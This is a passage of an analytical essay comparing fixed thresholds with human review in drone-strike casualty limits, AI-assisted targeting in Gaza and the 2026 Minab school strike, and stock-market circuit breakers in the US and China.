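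Uncertainty in the casualty counts is too small to explain the fall in civilian deaths after July 2011. The highest estimates after that date average 2.8 deaths a month, compared with 7.7 for the lowest estimates before it. A change in how reporters or officials labeled the dead could still explain part of the decline.

An existing downward trend is harder to rule out. Most of the people killed between 2005 and 2008 were civilians, and the civilian share had fallen well before 2011. Bennett-Jones points out that drones could stay in the air longer, that their missiles had become smaller and that the US had spent heavily on intelligence in the area. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology protects civilians only as far as the governing standard requires. That may be true, but deaths per strike fell again after May 2013, from 0.8 to 0.1, when the standard had supposedly been in force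 for two years. Either officials were slow to apply it fully or something else was improving too.

Raman and colleagues wanted to compare Pakistan with Afghanistan but lacked the data. Yemen offers a rough comparison. By Bennett-Jones's figures, strikes there killed an average of about one civilian each before Obama's speech and between 0.3 and 1.0 afterward, so there may have been no improvement. He suggests that American intelligence was poorer in Yemen, or that the military, which had more control there, applied the standard less rigorously than the CIA did in Pakistan. According to the Brookings article, some strikes in Yemen defended American forces and were held to a looser limit.

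Critics saw little effect even in Pakistan. The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer wrote that the new limits seemed to matter "only at the margins". In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Raman and colleagues reply that such critics miss the earlier drop because they date the change to the 2013 speech. This answers only part of the criticism, since a count starting in May 2013 would also show a steep fall, from 1.9 civilian deaths per strike to 0.1. Jaffer also objected that the "law" officials claimed to follow was their own, an objection that casualty figures can't settle.

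The standard probably caused part of the fall, but the data don't support a figure as exact as 12 deaths a month. We know even less about its drawbacks. A policy analyst told the researchers about "missed opportunities" to strike terrorists, but nobody has counted them. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal's campaign for "courageous restraint" saved civilians but increased American casualties, according to the Brookings article. Donald Trump returned to a standard of reasonable certainty soon after taking office in 2017.

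### Gaza: numbers approved in advance

Israel, by contrast, raised its limit. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that immediately after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, on a wide range of targets (summarized in Reuters, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024)). According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation, officers of that rank had never had such freedom, and the rules in earlier wars with Hamas allowed air strikes only when the military knew that no civilians would be hurt.

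The Forward reports that the military told the Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently acted lawfully. The dispute is therefore about whether the new rules were legal.

Eight months earlier, Abraham (2024) had described in *'Lavender'* how officers found people to strike under these rules. His investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike on a junior militant. Fortune (2024) repeats this figure but notes that it could not verify the unnamed sources. For senior commanders, the number could exceed 100, according to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation.

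Lavender reportedly supplied the names. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people Lavender had marked so that the air force could bomb them once they were home, usually at night with their families.

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. Ynet reports that intelligence staff got this figure by checking a random sample of Lavender's results. The rate must apply to the people Lavender marked, because 10 percent of Gaza's more than two million residents would be over 200,000 errors. On a list of 37,000, it means about 3,700 people with loose ties to a militant group or none.

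Abraham's sources said that the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind a name. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. *‘The machine did it coldly’*, The Guardian's parallel report (McKernan and Davies, 2024), quotes an officer who felt he had "zero added-value as a human".

This kind of check catches women whom Lavender has marked by mistake, but however alert the officer is, it can't catch a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone. In effect, the officers were applying a second fixed criterion by hand, and it missed nearly the same errors every time. They spent only 20 seconds on each name because the list was long, not because a missile was incoming, as it was for the Patriot crew with their single minute. One person would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds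 each, and 18 years of full-time work to review them at an hour each.

The army had wanted to remove this constraint. In a 2021 book, an officer whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

### The military's reply and the dispute since

The IDF denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It says the reported system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and does not contain a list of people whom the military may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. It says nobody makes this assessment by category, which contradicts the reports of a standard civilian-casualty limit for each rank. It also denies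 having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) interprets the IDF's own technical description as supervised classification, in which people define what the software should look for and it sorts new cases by those criteria. The IDF may call such software a database and its officers may call it AI. The IDF's statement also sets out what its directives require, whereas the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be accurate. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

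In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026) presented *'NAZA'*, a film about the bombing of Gaza named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The NAZA Documentary website says that 24 intelligence officers describe in the film how the military approved civilian deaths before each strike. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that these officers saw only part of the process. He argues that casualty estimates informed a decision that somebody else made.

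Grobman's distinction matters for deciding who was responsible. An intelligence officer who writes "12 civilians" on a form does not know whether a commander later called off the strike. But the distinction is not evidence of how often commanders did so, and the military has not published figures on strikes it rejected.

The estimates may also have been poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools, including one that used cell tower data to monitor the evacuation of neighborhoods, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If such a tool shows a full apartment block as nearly empty, a strike expected to stay within the casualty limit can still kill dozens of people.

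### How much the reviewer could change

The casualty limit may have mattered more than Lavender's errors and the 20-second reviews, which most of the public argument has been about. For example, if 100 strikes on homes each killed the target and 20 civilians nearby, and Lavender had marked ten of the targets wrongly, the strikes would kill 2,010 civilians, including the ten men marked by mistake. A reviewer who caught all ten errors would save 210 of them. The other 1,800 would still die in strikes on actual militants, which the reviewer would approve because they were within the limit.

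A limit of five would have stopped all 100 strikes unless planners found a time when the homes were nearly empty, even if the reviewer never looked beyond the estimate. These are worst-case figures, since 20 was a maximum and many strikes will have killed fewer people. But the proportions are similar with smaller households. At five bystanders per strike, the perfect reviewer would save 60 of 510 people.

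It is fairer to compare each force with its own earlier practice than to compare Gaza with Pakistan. Gaza is a dense urban area where, as the IDF emphasizes, Hamas operates from homes, hospitals and schools, while American drones targeted individuals in a thinly populated region. American officials approved strikes both before and after 2011, and Israeli officers did so both before and after October 7. In both cases civilian deaths moved in the direction expected from the change in the limit, though the aims and scale of Israel's war changed at the same time.

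A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. In the openly partisan analysis *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when officers can approve targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike gives very little indication of how many people will die. He cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That is about 430 targets a day, as many as there were American drone strikes in the whole Pakistan campaign. Even at the Pakistani average after July 2011 of 0.54 civilian deaths per strike, 15,000 strikes would kill about 8,000 civilians.

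## Human approval at high speed: the Minab school strike of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence suggests that the United States fired the missiles. American officers had approved the building as a target, apparently because an intelligence database still listed it as part of the naval base next door. A casualty limit like those for Pakistan and Gaza would probably not have stopped the strike, since planners expect few civilians in a building they believe is a military depot.

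### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

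"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is not a fixed criterion, and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The directive never defines "appropriate", and American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. Critics object that such loose wording rules out very little, since even an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour exercises some judgment. Many critics would prefer a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", though that phrase also needs a definition. In the directive's defense, requiring approval for every shot would be impractical for missile defenses such as Patriot.

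The directive had little bearing on the Minab strike. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies to coordinates people give it, and the Maven Smart System, which helped plan the strikes, is software for finding and ranking targets, not a weapon.

The military's targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, is more relevant. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, says the doctrine directs targeting officers to use current data and all available intelligence, and not simply to accept a label from a database. The laws of war also require doing everything feasible to verify a target. "Current" and "feasible" are both standards in Kaplow's sense, so somebody has to decide in each case whether the data is recent enough and which checks are feasible. Lawyers then review the target, and a three-star commander usually approves it, a former official told the Washington Post.

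### What is known about the strike

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, and a fence between them and a separate school entrance in 2016, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard. The school had blue and pink walls, a website and a label on online maps, according to Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026).

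A video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The US government still hasn't formally accepted responsibility. In June President Trump said "I don't think it was us". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Sources give different death tolls. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Some reports give Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, and others give it as the number of children, with 14 adults in addition. Airwars' count makes the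 second version unlikely. In March, Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This is compatible with the American account of a mistake, because US forces could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) says the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. News reports name two different crimes, an indiscriminate attack and an attack on a civilian object, possibly because the mission also examined a strike on a sports center in Lamerd.

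When only preliminary findings were available, Just Security argued that a war crime would be hard to prove under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. It called dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, since prosecutors would only have to show that someone had a duty to verify the target and neglected it.

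### What officials have told reporters

Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The DIA's entry labeled the school building as military. One of the Post's sources said the entry described it as a factory. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, used the DIA's data to produce coordinates for the missile (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026, published in the Oman Observer).

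In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, also reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked why the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

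Before the war, analysts had thousands of database entries to update, and they began with moving targets and sites that threatened American forces. Fixed sites came later, so on the first day of the war the entry for the base beside the school was more than ten years old. Harici reports that, according to CNN's sources, the database displayed warnings that such entries were out of date and needed revalidation. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list, and senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings in order to "speed things up". Two sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

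There should have been another check just before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It isn't clear whether anyone did so for Minab. It is also unclear who gave the final approval, or whether Central Command used target vetting, a further, optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target.

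### Maven's part

Maven, built mainly by Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports in one program. In the Iran campaign it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system, reading and summarizing documents.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the fullest account of Maven's role, a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in the internal review. They said Maven took in the outdated record and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

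Others see little or no role for AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not old fixed ones. Palantir declined to comment in March. It has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

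These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody has suggested that Maven created the military label, and this kind of error is older than Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using old maps, had mistaken it for the headquarters of an arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had checked. Maven may still have made this kind of error more dangerous by presenting it as a new recommendation and leaving people less time to doubt it. We can't say how much difference that made without knowing how carefully officers used the same database before they had Maven.

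The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. By March 11 American forces had hit 5,500 targets, about 460 a day, slightly more than Israel's daily average in the first weeks in Gaza. Anyone reviewing the school could have had more than 86 seconds to consider it, because many targets had been on American lists for years and many people shared the work. But no published account gives the time anybody spent on this one.

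Once the attack began, there was probably no time for a veto. According to Just Security, the principal gathered the children in a prayer room after the first of three missiles, and the second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the strikes. A father standing outside told the Washington Post that the later blasts came only five or ten seconds after the first. If he is right, nobody had time to see what the first missile had done and stop the others.

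### One record, many approvals

The DIA's label recorded a judgment about the building that was probably correct when it was made, more than a decade earlier. Once in the database, the label worked much like a fixed criterion, since it marked the building as something American forces could attack. It became outdated when the school moved out of the base. After that, analysts, lawyers and commanders could all do their jobs conscientiously and still approve the target if they relied on the label, since a lawyer, for example, would be right to say that a naval depot is a lawful target.

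Shared evidence can explain why so many reviews added so little. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20 percent of wrongly labeled buildings. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss only about one in 3,000 of those buildings. If they all read the same database entry, they will usually be wrong together, and the last four reviews will add almost nothing. The Patriot lieutenant and the officers who checked Lavender's names also had little independent evidence, but at Minab an internet search would have turned up the school.

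The people approving the strike had far more time than a Patriot crew. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the building was a fixed target. The pressure came from the number of targets and the decision to attack so many at once.

### Would an age limit have saved the school?

A rule against striking any fixed site on intelligence more than a year old would have applied to the school, whichever account of the evidence is right. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder, and CNN's sources said the record for the neighboring base was more than ten years old.

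The database already applied a test of this kind by flagging entries that were too old, but the flag was only a warning. If it had blocked those entries until someone checked them again, it would have kept the school off the first day's list until that check was done.

Another review might still have missed the school. Imagery that was seven years old in 2026 dates from about 2019, when the fence and the painted walls were already there. If reviewers used those images, they either didn't notice that the building had changed or didn't record it. A rule that an analyst can satisfy by opening the entry and clicking "revalidated" would have left the school on the target list every year. A useful rule would have to specify the work, for instance by requiring the analyst to compare a new image with an old one and search public maps for the address. Even then it would miss civilian uses that don't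 show on maps or in overhead images, such as families sheltering in a barracks.

The delay such a rule causes depends on how many entries are out of date. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 300 of the 1,000 targets on the first day were out of date, that three of those were civilian buildings, and that a proper check took two hours. The rule would stop 300 targets, 297 of them false alarms. Fifty analysts could check them all in 12 hours. If the whole list contained 3,000 out-of-date entries, the same analysts would need 120 hours, or three working weeks.

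Commanders could have struck the recently checked targets first and left the others until analysts reached them, without delaying the whole war by three weeks, which is a long time for a force that wants to attack by surprise. They did have a reason to hit the Guard's navy early, since it could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. But analysts had put off updating fixed sites because these were less urgent, and by that reasoning commanders could also have put off striking them.

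### The missing specialists

The Pentagon once had more people whose job was to look for civilians near targets. Congress created the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022, and by April 2023 the center had 30 civilian staff. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that one of its projects was to update the no-strike lists, which name schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said that everyone knew the lists were out of date, and that the work stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the center's staff.

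CNN's sources say Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists shrank from ten people to one. A Central Command spokesman denied in March that only one person was assigned to the work but gave no other number. Bloomberg reported that no such specialist assessed the school before the strike, partly because of the cuts.

At two hours per target, ten specialists could have checked about 200 targets a week, too few to get through thousands in the final weeks. They could have done more good over several years by adding schools to the no-strike list, since one correct entry protects a building even if later approvals are rushed. It is impossible to know whether they would have added this school in time.

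### The inquiry and the changes since

The military's investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The Pentagon had still not published them on November 26, according to Newsweek. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that commanders never ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

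Central Command has changed its procedures anyway. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also use more public information, and the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike are stricter.

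Part of this is a form of model review, though Maven only advises and a commander still decides. Its flags may work better than the old warnings. If many entries are years old, reviewers see out-of-date notices so often that they stop reading them, whereas a flag such as "online maps show a school here" is rare and gives them a reason to pause. But commanders approved targets in February despite warnings, and The Yeshiva World mentions no new rule to prevent them from doing so again. Maven also can't correct the official database, so if analysts don't fix a flagged entry, the building will still have a military label the next time someone draws up a list.

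## Automatic trading halts in the United States and China

American stock exchanges stop all trading for a fixed time when share prices fall far enough in a day. No official can override these halts, known as circuit breakers, whereas commanders could approve targets despite the Pentagon database's warnings about old entries. Unlike the Tornado's crew, who could not have known what a Patriot battery would fire at, traders know the exact thresholds for a halt and can act before the market reaches them. A published threshold may therefore cause some of the selling that regulators want it to interrupt.

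### Why exchanges set thresholds in advance

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. The exchanges had no joint plan for such a day. Price reports ran late, and by the middle of the next day trading had stopped in many stocks because sellers far outnumbered buyers. Options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, amid rumors that some clearinghouses, which guarantee trades, were in financial trouble. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady called these stoppages "ad hoc circuit breakers" and recommended planned ones. This account comes from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators.

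In October 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. These falls were then about 12 and 19 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wanted the halts to give traders time to find out what was happening and buyers time to appear. It said they were not an attempt to stop prices from reaching new levels.

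Halts may also prevent forced sales. Investors who buy shares with borrowed money must put up more cash when prices fall. If they are too slow, their brokers sell the shares, which pushes prices down further. A pause gives investors more time to deliver the cash. Subrahmanyam sets out this argument in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, alongside an objection from the economist Eugene Fama. Fama's objection is that a large fall is not excessive if the news is bad enough, and in that case a halt only delays the discovery of the right price.

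### The magnet effect

Subrahmanyam had raised another objection in 1994, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 percent and a halt begins at 7. An investor who planned to sell at three o'clock sells now instead, because the market may be closed by then. That sale pushes the market closer to a halt and gives the next investor more reason to hurry.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by a different method, comparing a mathematical model of a stock market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors cannot respond to news during a halt, so shares become riskier to own as a halt becomes more likely, and their price falls until someone is willing to hold them through it. In the model, prices swing more widely as the market nears the threshold, and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

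The magnet effect depends on traders knowing where the threshold is. *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) compared fixed thresholds with halts called at officials' discretion. Officials can consider more than the price, such as whether buyers have disappeared, and traders can't rush to trade before a threshold that hasn't been announced. The economist Lester Telser had counted predictability as an advantage of rules in 1981. Investors can plan around a predictable closure, and some will plan to sell before it happens.

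American exchanges use fixed thresholds to halt trading after sharp price moves, but they can also halt individual stocks at their discretion, for example before important company news. In *Why can't I trade?*, Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018) counted at least five of these discretionary halts on 97 percent of trading days between 2012 and 2015.

### How the American halts work

Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Each morning a computer calculates the index values 7, 13 and 20 percent below the previous day's close, and from 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second. A fall of 7 percent stops trading in all American stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt can happen twice in a day or begin after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for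 the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large investment and trading firms, describes the procedure.

People have almost no part in the decision to halt trading. When a halt looked likely in March 2020, staff at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators, but only to coordinate. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where investors trade futures on the index, waited for the announcement on that call and then halted trading by hand. This took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in that time.

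A separate mechanism for single stocks, called limit up–limit down, forbids trades outside a band around a reference price, the average price of trades in the past five minutes. The reference changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Moise, 2023) gives the band widths since February 2020. Tier 1 consists of the stocks in two indexes of large companies, plus some heavily traded funds, and tier 2 is everything else.

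| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the bands are twice as wide, except for tier 2 stocks above $3.

For example, a tier 1 stock with a reference price of $40 can trade within 5 percent of that price, between $38 and $42. If the five-minute average slips to $39.70, the reference stays at $40 because the change is only 0.75 percent. If the average falls to $39.40, a change of 1.5 percent, the reference becomes $39.40 and the band runs from $37.43 to $41.37. If the cheapest offer to sell then drops to $37.43, buyers have 15 seconds to take up the offers at that price. If they don't, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it for at least five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

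The band follows the price, so the mechanism reacts to the speed of a fall and not to its size. If a stock lost 1 percent of its price every minute, the five-minute average would be only about 2.5 percent above the current price, and the price would never reach the edge of the band. The stock could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a pause.

The rules leave one decision to people. Sometimes the highest bid for a stock is below the band while the lowest offer is inside it. Nobody can sell to that bidder, but the 15-second clock doesn't start. The main exchange may declare a pause in this "straddle state" if it thinks one is needed. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) reports an average of 141 straddle states a day that lasted five minutes or more. Some lasted most of the day, but no exchange had ever used its power to declare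 a pause.

### October 1997: thresholds in points

The 1988 thresholds were set in points, so they represented smaller percentage falls as the Dow rose. A fall of 250 points was 12 percent of the Dow in 1988 but 4.5 percent by July 1996. The officials who proposed the thresholds had expected quarterly reviews, but the exchanges left them unchanged for eight years. In early 1997, after regulators repeatedly urged them to act, the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. The SEC thought even these were too low, and the Dow kept rising.

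On October 27, 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., triggering a 30-minute trading halt. The drop was 4.5 percent, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which called for a one-hour halt. Only half an hour of the trading day was left, so the market closed early, down 7.2 percent. The next day it rose 4.7 percent.

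The Dow started the day at about 7,715, so a 12 percent threshold, as in 1988, would have been 926 points. The index fell 554 points that day, which would not have halted trading.

Staff of the President's Working Group found that the first halt had been unnecessary. Brokers were not short of cash, their systems had no backlogs, and most traders spent the half hour waiting. In this report's terms, the halt was a false alarm caused by an outdated criterion.

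The staff thought the second threshold might have worsened the decline. Stocks in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning and by 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, but by 0.10 percent a minute once trading resumed. Investors may have rushed to sell before the market closed for the day. However, the fall slowed just before 3:30, when such a magnet effect should have been strongest, and the staff said a single event could not settle the question. They saw no clear magnet effect before the first halt. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow had come within seven points of the first threshold and then recovered by about 70 points.

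In April 1998 the exchanges changed the thresholds to falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which they converted into points every quarter. They also decided that a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. would not halt trading, so that the market could close normally.

The NYSE had another outdated criterion, called the sidecar. If S&P 500 futures fell by 12 points, a threshold set in October 1988, the exchange held computerized orders for large baskets of stocks in a separate file for five minutes. This happened 37 times in 1997. The held orders had never been lopsided enough to justify halting trading in even one stock.

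### August 2015: pauses during a recovery

The wider thresholds did not halt trading in the next crash. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes, while some individual shares traded for a penny. The drop was smaller than the 10 percent threshold, and it came after 2:30 p.m., when a 10 percent drop no longer triggered a halt. Regulators responded with the current thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent, based on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

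They also introduced pauses for single stocks. The first version paused a stock after any trade 10 percent away from its price in the previous five minutes, so a mistyped order could trigger one. In 2013 it began to be replaced by limit up–limit down, which uses quoted prices and blocks trades outside a price band.

Its first severe test came on August 24, 2015, when heavy selling hit the market at the opening. Of the 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds whose shares trade like stocks, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The other 80 percent of exchange-traded products had none.

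SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that pauses were more likely in funds where trading had surged and where buyers and sellers had withdrawn their standing orders. The quarter of funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. A fund's size and usual volatility made no consistent difference. Most of the first pauses came within 15 minutes of the opening, even though the bands were then twice their normal width.

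Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports from the SEC's study that 60 percent of the day's pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The design of the price bands makes this likely. If a fund holds shares worth $50 but panicked selling has kept its price near $40 for five minutes, the reference price is $40, and a 10 percent band prevents anyone from paying more than $44. A bid of $49 would bring the price closer to the value of the fund's shares, but the rule treats it as an abnormal jump.

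Trading in one fund that holds the less volatile stocks in the S&P 500 paused five times between 9:30 and 10:00. Three times, trading resumed for 15 seconds, the time it takes to trigger another pause. SEC staff found that the exchange NYSE Arca also limited how quickly funds could rebound by allowing only small price changes in each reopening auction, as Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports. Arca proposed widening those limits.

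The market-wide circuit breaker failed in the opposite way. Prices fell by more than 7 percent that morning, but trading continued because the official index was out of date. The index used prices from each stock's main exchange. The NYSE opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. It showed a fall of 5.2 percent when the largest fund that tracks it was down 7.8 percent, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC's summary. Like the Patriot crew that got no reply from the Tornado, the computer could not detect that an input was missing.

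This missed halt may have done no harm. The fund hit its low at about 9:35 and by 9:40 had risen back above its opening price. A 15-minute halt at the low would have kept the market closed throughout that recovery.

The exchanges later changed how they set the day's first reference price for a stock with no trade in its opening auction. They had used the midpoint between the first bid and offer, which was often far from a realistic price. Since July 2016 they have used the previous day's close. Pauses in such stocks became less frequent, but long straddle states became more frequent, so part of the problem shifted from pauses to straddle states. In February 2020 the exchanges also removed the double-width bands at the opening.

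### January 2016: four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell 7 percent, the market closed for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the new rule, and again on January 7. Each time the second halt came within minutes of the reopening, and on January 7 trading was over by 10 a.m. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed.

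The Chinese design closely resembled the one that had worked badly in New York in 1997, when the two halts began at falls of 4.5 and 7.1 percent and the second ended trading for the day. The MWCB Working Group says the American industry had blamed the 1997 problems on thresholds that were low and close together and on a second halt that closed the market. After a 5 percent fall, Chinese investors who feared being locked in until the next day had to sell before the market fell another two percentage points.

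Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model of circuit breakers, adds in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China needed wider thresholds because its share prices normally move more than American ones. Hypothetically, if prices typically move 1 percent a day, a fall of 7 percent is seven times the usual movement. If they typically move 2 percent, a fall of 5 percent is only two and a half times the usual movement, so halts at that threshold will interrupt a lot of ordinary trading.

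The circuit breaker may not have been the only cause of the sell-off. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire that week, which gave other investors a separate reason to sell early.

### March 2020: four halts in ten days

When the coronavirus pandemic began, American exchanges had not halted the whole market since 1997. They then did so four times in ten days, each time at the 7 percent threshold.

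| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On March 16 the halt began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had traded on their main exchange.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became steadier. The rules were still formally a pilot, and the group recommended making them permanent with the same thresholds. It rejected the idea of preventing halts just after the market opens.

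The main changes were in futures. The CME had limited overnight falls in S&P 500 futures to 5 percent, and futures had hit that limit before three of the four halts. In October 2020 the CME widened the limit to 7 percent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks, to give traders some idea of the right price when the stock market reopened.

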